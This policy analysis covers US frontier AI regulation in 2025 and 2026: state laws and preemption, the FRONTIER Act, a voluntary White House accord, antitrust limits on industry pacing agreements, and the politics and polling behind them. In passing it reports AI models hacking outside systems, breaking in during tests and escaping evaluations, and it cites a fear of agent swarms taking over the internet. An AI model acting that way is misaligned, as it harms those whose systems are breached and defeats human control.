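Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't reasonably follow 50 sets of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is not evidence that SB 53 costs much.

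Only three states have comparable frontier safety laws, and a company that has written a safety plan for one can reuse most of it for the others. California's $500 million revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the state's strictest duties. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote in December 2025 that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing laws.

State rules do conflict in other areas. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. That is a problem, especially for small companies. But child safety is one of the subjects the White House would leave largely to the states, so its plan might not resolve this conflict.

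A better argument for a national rule concerns training. A company can show different privacy notices in Texas and California, but it usually trains a model once for the whole country. If California restricted training, Texans would get the restricted model without having voted for anyone who made the rule. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the center-left technology group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR of "a creep of blue state laws". This effect on other states matters little when a state only asks for a report. It would matter much more if California adopted the cap on self-improvement that Newsom's office recommended in November, because California legislators would then set the pace of research for most of the leading American companies.

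The argument from national competitiveness also applies more to some state rules than to others. The executive order presents light regulation as a condition of winning the AI race, and a state limit on training could slow American companies. A duty to publish a plan and report accidents is very unlikely to slow them, given how much they spend on each model. Most would have more to do under the FRONTIER Act, with its yearly audits and emergency orders, than under SB 53. A company that would accept the federal bill in exchange for an override of state laws presumably does not think reporting rules would give China the lead.

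Opponents of preemption argue mainly that states have acted while Congress has not. SB 53 and its counterparts are the main binding American laws written specifically for the catastrophic risks of frontier models. If Congress overrode them and then failed to replace them, companies could go back to voluntary promises. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, praised Texas, Florida and Utah for holding technology companies accountable while Congress "fiddled". Cochrane is concerned mostly with children, but he reaches the same position on state power as many Democrats.

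Supporters of a federal law reply that the state laws are weak. California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety plan, but it can't order the company to adopt a better one or stop using a dangerous model. Supporters also point out that federal officials have classified intelligence and could act nationwide. The supporters are right about these federal advantages, but Congress would have to use them. The March framework would have removed the state rules without requiring anything comparable from developers.

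A temporary override carries some of the same risk. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. They warned that companies would use it in court against state laws that the sponsors might not have meant to displace. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. That division is fairly sensible, and it would leave Congress in charge of the subject that SB 53 covers, as long as Congress regulated it.

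### Federal duties in exchange for an override

Negotiators have sought roughly this deal, in which developers would accept binding federal safety duties and states would stop imposing their own. Several Democrats were willing to consider it. Scott Peters of California backed the June draft and then the FRONTIER Act, which he said would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Sam Liccardo, who organized the letter against the September recess, told reporters, "We need to get Jay's legislation done."

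But the deal's override of state laws would be easier to enforce than its safety duties. A company sued by California could ask a judge to dismiss the case without any agency's help, while the safety duties would depend on officials to write rules, inspect companies and seek penalties. Democrats had little reason to trust the Trump administration with that work after it had opposed even a Republican's reporting bill in Utah. If the administration did nothing, companies would get the override they wanted without anyone enforcing the safety duties.

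The FRONTIER Act partly answers this worry by letting state attorneys general sue companies for violating some of the federal duties. According to *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), they could also opt in to receive audit and incident reports. But the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), gives the U.S. attorney general priority in cases about outside verification. A state could not sue a company over a violation while a federal suit over it was pending, and a state suit already under way would pause if a federal one followed. A reluctant administration could therefore delay a state by filing a weak case of its own.

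Many Republicans object to the other half of the deal, which would give a federal agency power to write rules for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to a new under secretary, whereas the White House framework opposed a new rulemaking body. John Thune had a similar worry about giving the Commerce Department rulemaking power in the Senate bill. Democrats would be giving up state laws for duties that could quickly go out of date if no agency could write new rules, but an agency with that power is the kind of regulator that Republicans wanted preemption to protect companies from.

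Trahan's proposed floor would let Democrats keep stronger state laws but would offer companies little, because the weaker state rules it would remove are the easiest to follow. A floor might still attract some companies if the federal rules were strong enough that few states wanted to exceed them, as Butler of EPIC has suggested. That would require Republicans to accept stricter federal rules than most have supported so far.

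Delay is also changing what each side has to offer. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year despite CCIA's request for a veto. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If those states pass frontier AI laws, companies will want an override more, but Congress will have to remove more existing protections to provide it.

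Negotiators could make the exchange less risky by keeping each state rule until an equivalent federal rule is working. SB 53 already allows something similar for incident reports. If California's Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as the state's, it can let companies follow the federal rule instead. A company would then file one report, and California could withdraw the permission if the federal rule became weaker.

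## The White House accord as an alternative to law

On September 29, 2026, the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill in the Senate, Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on AI safety. The companies promised to set up safety teams, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results. Trump had already tried to weaken state AI laws with his December 2025 executive order, and in his March 2026 framework he asked Congress for very little regulation of frontier models. The accord became his administration's main response to the summer's break-ins.

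### Trump's position

On Sunday, September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also complained that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. On Monday he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

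Trump argued that new rules were unnecessary because the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He wrote that his administration had used it to stop people like Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*. He may have been thinking of the June export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. That month he had also ordered a voluntary program for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). He had earlier supported kill switches, which several bills in Congress would require.

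These positions can be reconciled, because Trump seems willing to let the government stop a dangerous model as long as the president decides when. He has mostly resisted standing rules, which would bind companies in advance and could also restrict his own officials, as the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and hearings would.

By late September his tone had softened. He had dinner with Amodei on September 27 and two days later said Amodei "has been fantastic". Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the endorsement of outside auditors as a real change, because officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the audits. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI, and David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The midterm elections were five weeks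 away, and in a Quinnipiac poll more than 70% of voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails.

Also on September 29, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. Researchers reserve the term for AI that surpasses humans, but Trump uses it for all AI, including spam filters, so the accord's title means only that the accord is about AI. The order did not change any statute, though officials had 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress to consider.

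### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended the White House lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

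The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models, during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check that these controls worked and fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator would then check the controls independently, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that someone acted on them.

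Because the accord covers training, it would have applied to the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee might have helped, since a safety team could have taken such warnings to the board. But the board could also have ignored them, and the accord would not have required the company to tell the government or the public.

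Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Other laws might still apply to a company that breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, which matters to Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But anyone suing would have to prove that the company broke its promise to keep "robust" controls, and the accord does not define "robust".

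On December 3, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

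Companies could therefore hire auditors a month before the standards exist. It is also unclear whether all six will use the same standards. If each writes its own, a company with weak standards could get a better report than a stricter competitor. The announced dates do not include a deadline for auditors to finish an assessment.

### The accord compared with a statute

The FRONTIER Act is the most useful comparison, because it also relies on internal controls and outside auditors.

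| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Six companies that chose to sign | Frontier developers, with stricter duties above set levels of revenue and AI spending |
| Who checks | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An outside auditor, plus a federally licensed verifier for the largest companies |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
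| Can a later president drop it? | Yes, at any time | No, though the president's officials could enforce it weakly |

Microsoft is outside the accord because it did not sign, whereas the FRONTIER Act would apply to it as long as it developed frontier models. The accord's six signatories include every company known to have disclosed a break-in by its own models during tests, so the accord probably covers the most urgent cases. It would not cover a new company that entered the market next year and chose not to join.

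The checks differ more than the table suggests, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. *The American Conservative* reports in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An auditor with a contract of that size has a strong reason to keep its client happy. Auditors of public companies once had the same problem. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, and Andersen approved its misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. The FRONTIER Act's federal licenses would serve a similar purpose, and new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors.

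A company can also abandon the accord without waiting for a new president. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had already made voluntary commitments to Joe Biden in 2023, including a promise to have independent experts help test their models before release. Those commitments did not prevent the 2026 break-ins, although they were less specific about internal models than the accord is. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would last longer, but a president who disliked it could appoint officials who rarely used it. Even then, companies would have a reason to comply, because state attorneys general could enforce some of the act's duties.

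### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies could keep every promise in the accord without slowing down. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that better controls needed time to catch up with AI's growing abilities. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one behind the Hugging Face attack could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic promised to do so even if its competitors did not. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, while their governments sought an understanding with authoritarian ones.

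An agreement on the rate of progress might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law that prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, courts often weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat some agreements between competitors as illegal regardless of their benefits, including those that do nothing except limit output.

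If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train any larger models for six months, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output and refuse to consider whether it made anyone safer. The companies' legal risk would be much lower if they instead shared a method for detecting agents that had escaped a test and each kept setting its own schedule.

Safety has failed as a defense before. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that Congress had chosen competition as national policy. Trump's signature would not protect the companies either. In 1940 oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of their plan and approved it. The Court held that such approval did not make them immune,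 because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised this problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. In September, Amodei asked for government mediation or a narrow antitrust waiver. The waiver would let competing companies discuss joint limits on how fast they develop AI, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

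Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver, according to the Associated Press. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company did not need one for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. This doesn't really contradict Amodei, because the talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety, which is much easier to defend than a joint slowdown. But OpenAI's approach leaves out the part of Amodei's plan that would slow development.

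On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, since competitors can express the same opinion independently. Still, Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, and the private safety talks give the subscribers' lawyers something to investigate. The accord may create more risk because the signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

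The House Democrats who signed Sam Liccardo's letter against the September recess had included an antitrust waiver among their proposals, but no House bill to grant one seems to have followed. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the effort to attach it to must-pass legislation, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the text was already in the defense bill. The exemption would protect Anthropic if it warned OpenAI about a new way for agents to escape, but apparently not if the two companies agreed to train more slowly.

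A broader waiver has opponents on the left and the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the Trump administration used that term to mean that large companies wanted protection from competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies have raised the same concern.

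Their suspicion is reasonable. Companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could easily choose a pace that suits their profits. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting a waiver to specific safety measures, requiring government officials to attend the companies' discussions and setting an end date. The president could also try the Defense Production Act, which allows him to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants some antitrust protection. But an administration that considers the request an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to use it.

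A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors. The mandatory waiting period that Amodei later proposed is one example. In his September essay, Amodei called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

### A substitute for a law, or preparation for one

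Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Supporters can point out that, if the companies meet their December deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while Congress had discussed frontier AI since 2023 without requiring any audits. Companies can also revise their controls as models change, whereas detailed rules in a statute could soon be out of date.

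These advantages depend on the companies' interests staying in line with safety. An auditor might find a serious flaw in a new model that the company could fix by delaying the release for two months. If a competitor were about to release a similar model, the delay could cost the company billions of dollars. Its board might still choose to wait, but the accord would not penalize the company for going ahead, and the company could not safely ask its competitor to wait too.

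Some signatories apparently did not think the accord was enough. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". By early November, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill that would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

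The draft also contains much that would benefit Anthropic. It would override some state laws. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend one. This would give the company much more protection than it had in June, when the government took its models offline. Anthropic's support for a law is therefore partly self-interested, but its decision to draft one suggests that it was not satisfied with voluntary promises.

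The accord's text supports the view that it could lead to a law. The signatories accepted that it might eventually be sensible to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", as The Western Journal quotes them. Companies that already have an auditor and a board committee would find the FRONTIER Act cheaper to comply with and would have less reason to fight it. Republicans would also find it harder to reject outside audits in principle after Trump endorsed them.

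The precedent from 2023 is discouraging, however. The companies that made commitments to Biden said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect, and three years later Congress had passed no such rules. Voluntary promises did not cause that failure by themselves, but they can give members who oppose a law a respectable reason to wait.

The accord could be more useful this time if it produces evidence. Congress could learn from the auditors' first reports which controls work, how much audits cost and how often companies ignore the results. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. The companies' minimum standards are due only one day earlier, so the officials will probably have to write most of their report before they can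 see whether the accord is working.

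## How divisions between and within the parties shaped the outcomes

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no binding alternative to the voluntary White House accord. The table lists the main proposals in Congress, roughly in the order their sponsors made them.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage | What halted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on state AI laws | House Republicans, Cruz (R) | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Passed the House, May 2025 | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
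| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require federal testing | Introduced, September 2025 | Leaders scheduled no vote |
| Data center moratorium | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt construction | Senate committee, March 2026 | Cruz's committee did not advance it |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require safety plans and audits; allow emergency orders | House committee, July 2026 | Dispute over state laws; no floor time |
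| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require shutdown controls | Introduced, July 2026 | Leaders scheduled no vote |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Track how well AI does AI research | Introduced, August 2026 | Leaders scheduled no vote |
| Special session or canceled recess | Luna (R); separately, 107 House Democrats | Have Congress meet to act on AI | Public appeals, September 2026 | Johnson refused, and Trump called no session |
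| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Senate floor request, September 16 | Paul (R) objected |
| Senate safety bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make developers guard against catastrophe | Private talks, September 2026 | Dispute over mandatory testing and rulemaking |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Committees in both chambers | Introduced after the House had left; no vote |
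| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Pause self-improving AI | Announced, September 28 | Apparently never introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Give federal reviewers early access to models | Senate floor request, September 29 | Cruz (R) objected |

Only the freeze on state laws passed either chamber, and it would have reduced the regulation of AI.

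### Why the proposals stalled

Opposition between the parties explains some of the failures. No Republican was a lead sponsor of either of Sanders's bills or Khanna's, only Democrats signed Liccardo's letter against the recess, and a Republican blocked Warner. But five of the twelve proposals had lead sponsors from both parties, and none of those got past a committee.

Cross-party cooperation tends to revive after a crisis, as Solender points out. After the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, the Congress of 2021 and 2022 passed major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns with votes from both parties. President Biden wanted to sign each of those bills, and the majority's leaders made time for them. In September 2026 Congress again had a crisis and bipartisan bills, but the president was hostile and the Speaker wanted to adjourn.

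Splits within the parties fit more of the cases. Paul blocked a bill from a fellow Republican. Democrats disagreed over whether the FRONTIER Act should override state laws, and Cantwell wanted a stronger Senate bill than the one Klobuchar was negotiating. Republicans were divided over the freeze on state laws even when the House passed it 215 to 214 as part of a budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. Splits don't explain well what happened to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, though, because it went a year without a vote on which either party could divide.

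Leaders' control of the agenda explains more of the outcomes than any other factor. Johnson refused to keep the House in session and gave no floor time to the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, and Thune did not bring up Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. House members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, used one in November 2025 to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. But the FRONTIER Act had only 11 co-sponsors a year later, so Johnson was not the only obstacle to its winning a majority.

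A leader could stop a bill alone, but needed many other people to pass one. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule but still could not produce a bill he was helping to write. House leaders and Cruz wanted the freeze on state laws, but they lost.

Lack of time is the weakest explanation. It fits the superintelligence ban, which Sanders and Casar introduced six weeks before the election, and Khanna's plan, which came even later. But Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had been pending since September 2025, and Sanders's data center bill since March. Time was also short partly because Johnson had cut days from the calendar.

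Party divisions and leaders' control over votes probably worked together. A vote on AI would have made Republicans choose between a president who called the danger a hoax and voters who were worried about it, and Johnson spared them that choice by not holding one.

### The Republican factions

Johnson and most of the House leadership wanted companies to regulate themselves. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the second-ranking House Republican, had also supported broad bans on state regulation, NEPM reported. Trump, Sacks and several outside groups took the same side. Thune was more open to federal rules but wanted them to be light.

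The populists distrust large technology companies and worry about what AI will do to workers and children. The best known of them is Steve Bannon, a political show host who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017. On September 15, Bannon and Sanders headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly", a forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. They spoke separately, but both called for restrictions on AI.

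This alliance was narrower than it sounds, because Bannon could not count on the three Republicans closest to it in Congress to support the same law. Hawley would make companies submit to federal testing, and he has also proposed the GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children and make it a crime to offer them sexually explicit chatbots. Luna asked for a special session but named no bill for it to pass. Banks wanted the government to study self-improving AI but favored voluntary testing.

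Too few Republican senators also supported binding rules for AI developers. In the 119th Congress, a bill backed by every Senate Democrat still needed 13 Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Hawley, Blackburn and Kennedy had each proposed binding duties for developers, but even with their votes the bill would have needed ten more. Thune and Cruz could probably have brought most of those ten if they had reached a deal with Klobuchar, so their private talks affected the outcome more than Bannon's speeches did.

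Other Republicans fit neither camp. Obernolte and Moran wrote detailed safety bills without joining the populists' attack on technology companies. Some Republicans outside Congress changed sides as voters turned against data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas predicted in 2025 that the state would become the "epicenter of AI development", then said in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Attorney General Ken Paxton also switched. Both lost in November, Abbott to a Democrat who called the permit halt a pause "in name only".

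### The Democratic factions

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants a ban on superintelligence, as do Sanders and Ansari. Khanna supports the ban as well as his own bill. They describe AI as both a threat to human survival and a question of economic power. After the election, Casar said the House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", as quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

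Trahan, Lieu and Warner would let companies keep building more capable models as long as someone outside the company could check them or shut them down. A Democrat can vote for audits now and a ban later without being inconsistent, but the arguments for the two policies conflict. The case for audits depends on a good enough auditor being able to tell when a system is safe, while Sanders says that many experts think nobody can control what the companies are building.

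Some senior Democrats did not choose between the two approaches. Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until Congress had written rules, including mandatory safeguards and a testing program. Jeffries called for decisive action on "slowing things down" without committing to either approach. A smaller number of Democrats were closer to the industry. Jimmy Panetta of California, for example, benefited from nearly $600,000 in spending by an industry-funded group. He said he had concerns about AI but stressed American innovation and competitiveness, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

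NPR observed in September that Democrats appeared ready to wait for a majority. That is hard to test, because Democrats who wanted to wait and those who wanted a stronger law would both have rejected a weak bill that month. It was clearly not true of every Democrat, since Cantwell gave specific reasons for opposing the Senate draft and Warner tried to pass a bill at once. It is more plausible of the party's leaders, who had little to gain from a compromise that would have let Republican candidates claim they had dealt with AI.

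### Were the warnings partisan?

Some of the industry's allies suggested that the September warnings were a campaign to build support for Democratic proposals. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser, runs Innovation Council Action, a group that supports the president's AI agenda. He said in September that the calls for regulation were "naked political activism" and not about safety, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. The nonprofits that Cruz and Sacks suspected of working with Coxon do have some ties to Anthropic's staff.

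Coxon said the decision to resign was his own. Anthropic had said earlier that its work on safety and policy was sincere and that the risks were real.

Budowich was right that people who worry about AI safety are politically active, and some of them spent heavily on the midterms. But two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead their largest campaign network, Public First. It backed candidates from both parties, including Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. The charge also fits badly with Hawley and Bannon, who have no interest in helping Democrats.

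The public has nevertheless begun to divide along ideological lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Republicans in Congress therefore faced less new pressure from their own voters than Democrats did.

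### What voters said

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The parties were closer on what the government should do. Majorities of both said keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were very important, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts overall support for each at eight in ten. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China.

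Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A larger share, 86%, wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

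Support for a pause depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken online from September 13 to 15, found 48% in favor of pausing AI development and 31% in favor of continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). People who had voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% against. Voters on the left favored one by 58% to 28%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

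Wording may also hide or reveal party differences. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters to choose among policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, and *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) described partisan differences as "negligible". Overriding state laws was the least popular proposal. The institute wants stricter rules, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion. Still, Republicans and Democrats could plausibly agree more about safety standards than about whether AI is moving too fast, because people can want a product tested without having an opinion about its pace.

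On November 3, an exit poll asked 79,668 voters how important several issues had been to their vote. AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56%, including 23% who called them "crucial". The 56% is high for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but it was the lowest figure among the five issues listed in Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026). The others were government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the Iran war (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

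Local votes the same day were more lopsided. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data center development, NDTV Profit reported, and Nazzaro and Frazin found that data centers lost overwhelmingly where they were on the ballot. Activists are more likely to organize a vote where they expect to win, so these places were not a random sample. But opposition was common elsewhere too. Quinnipiac also found that 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

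It is harder to say what the ballot measures mean for Congress. A resident who votes against a data center may be worried about electricity bills, noise or water, and not care how OpenAI tests its models. Republicans who oppose data centers may also keep voting Republican, as most did in November, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

### Why concern did not become agreement

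If senators had divided in the same proportions as Quinnipiac's respondents, 30 would have wanted to stop the development of powerful AI, 47 would have wanted to slow it down, and 23 would have wanted something else or had no opinion. Although 77 senators would have wanted a change, neither a bill to stop development nor a bill to slow it down would have reached 60 votes unless some senators accepted their second choice. Those who wanted to stop development might refuse if they thought a modest law would make Congress feel it had solved the problem.

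The 47 would also have disagreed with each other. One might want federal testers to examine models, another might want companies to hire auditors, and a third might accept either, but only if California kept its own law. A senator writing a bill has to settle these points, which a poll question about whether AI needs guardrails leaves open.

Americans also disagree about which danger from AI is more worrying. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Sanders's bills are meant to address job losses, electricity costs and extinction together, which may attract more supporters but gives opponents more to object to. A narrow bill on loss of control would be easier to write, but it would leave out human misuse of AI, which is the bigger worry for most people.

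Neither party could be sure of gaining votes by acting. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, the Los Angeles Times reported. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better at handling the issue. Trump had more to lose, since 67% disapproved of his record on AI. But voters who cared more about corruption or prices were unlikely to punish a member of Congress just because Congress hadn't passed an AI law.

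### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The exact total is uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) finds a total of $5.79 million in the companies' own filings and attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

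The companies did not all want the same thing, so these totals do not measure opposition to regulation. Anthropic usually asks for stricter rules than its competitors. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, which a company might want whether or not it supported the FRONTIER Act.

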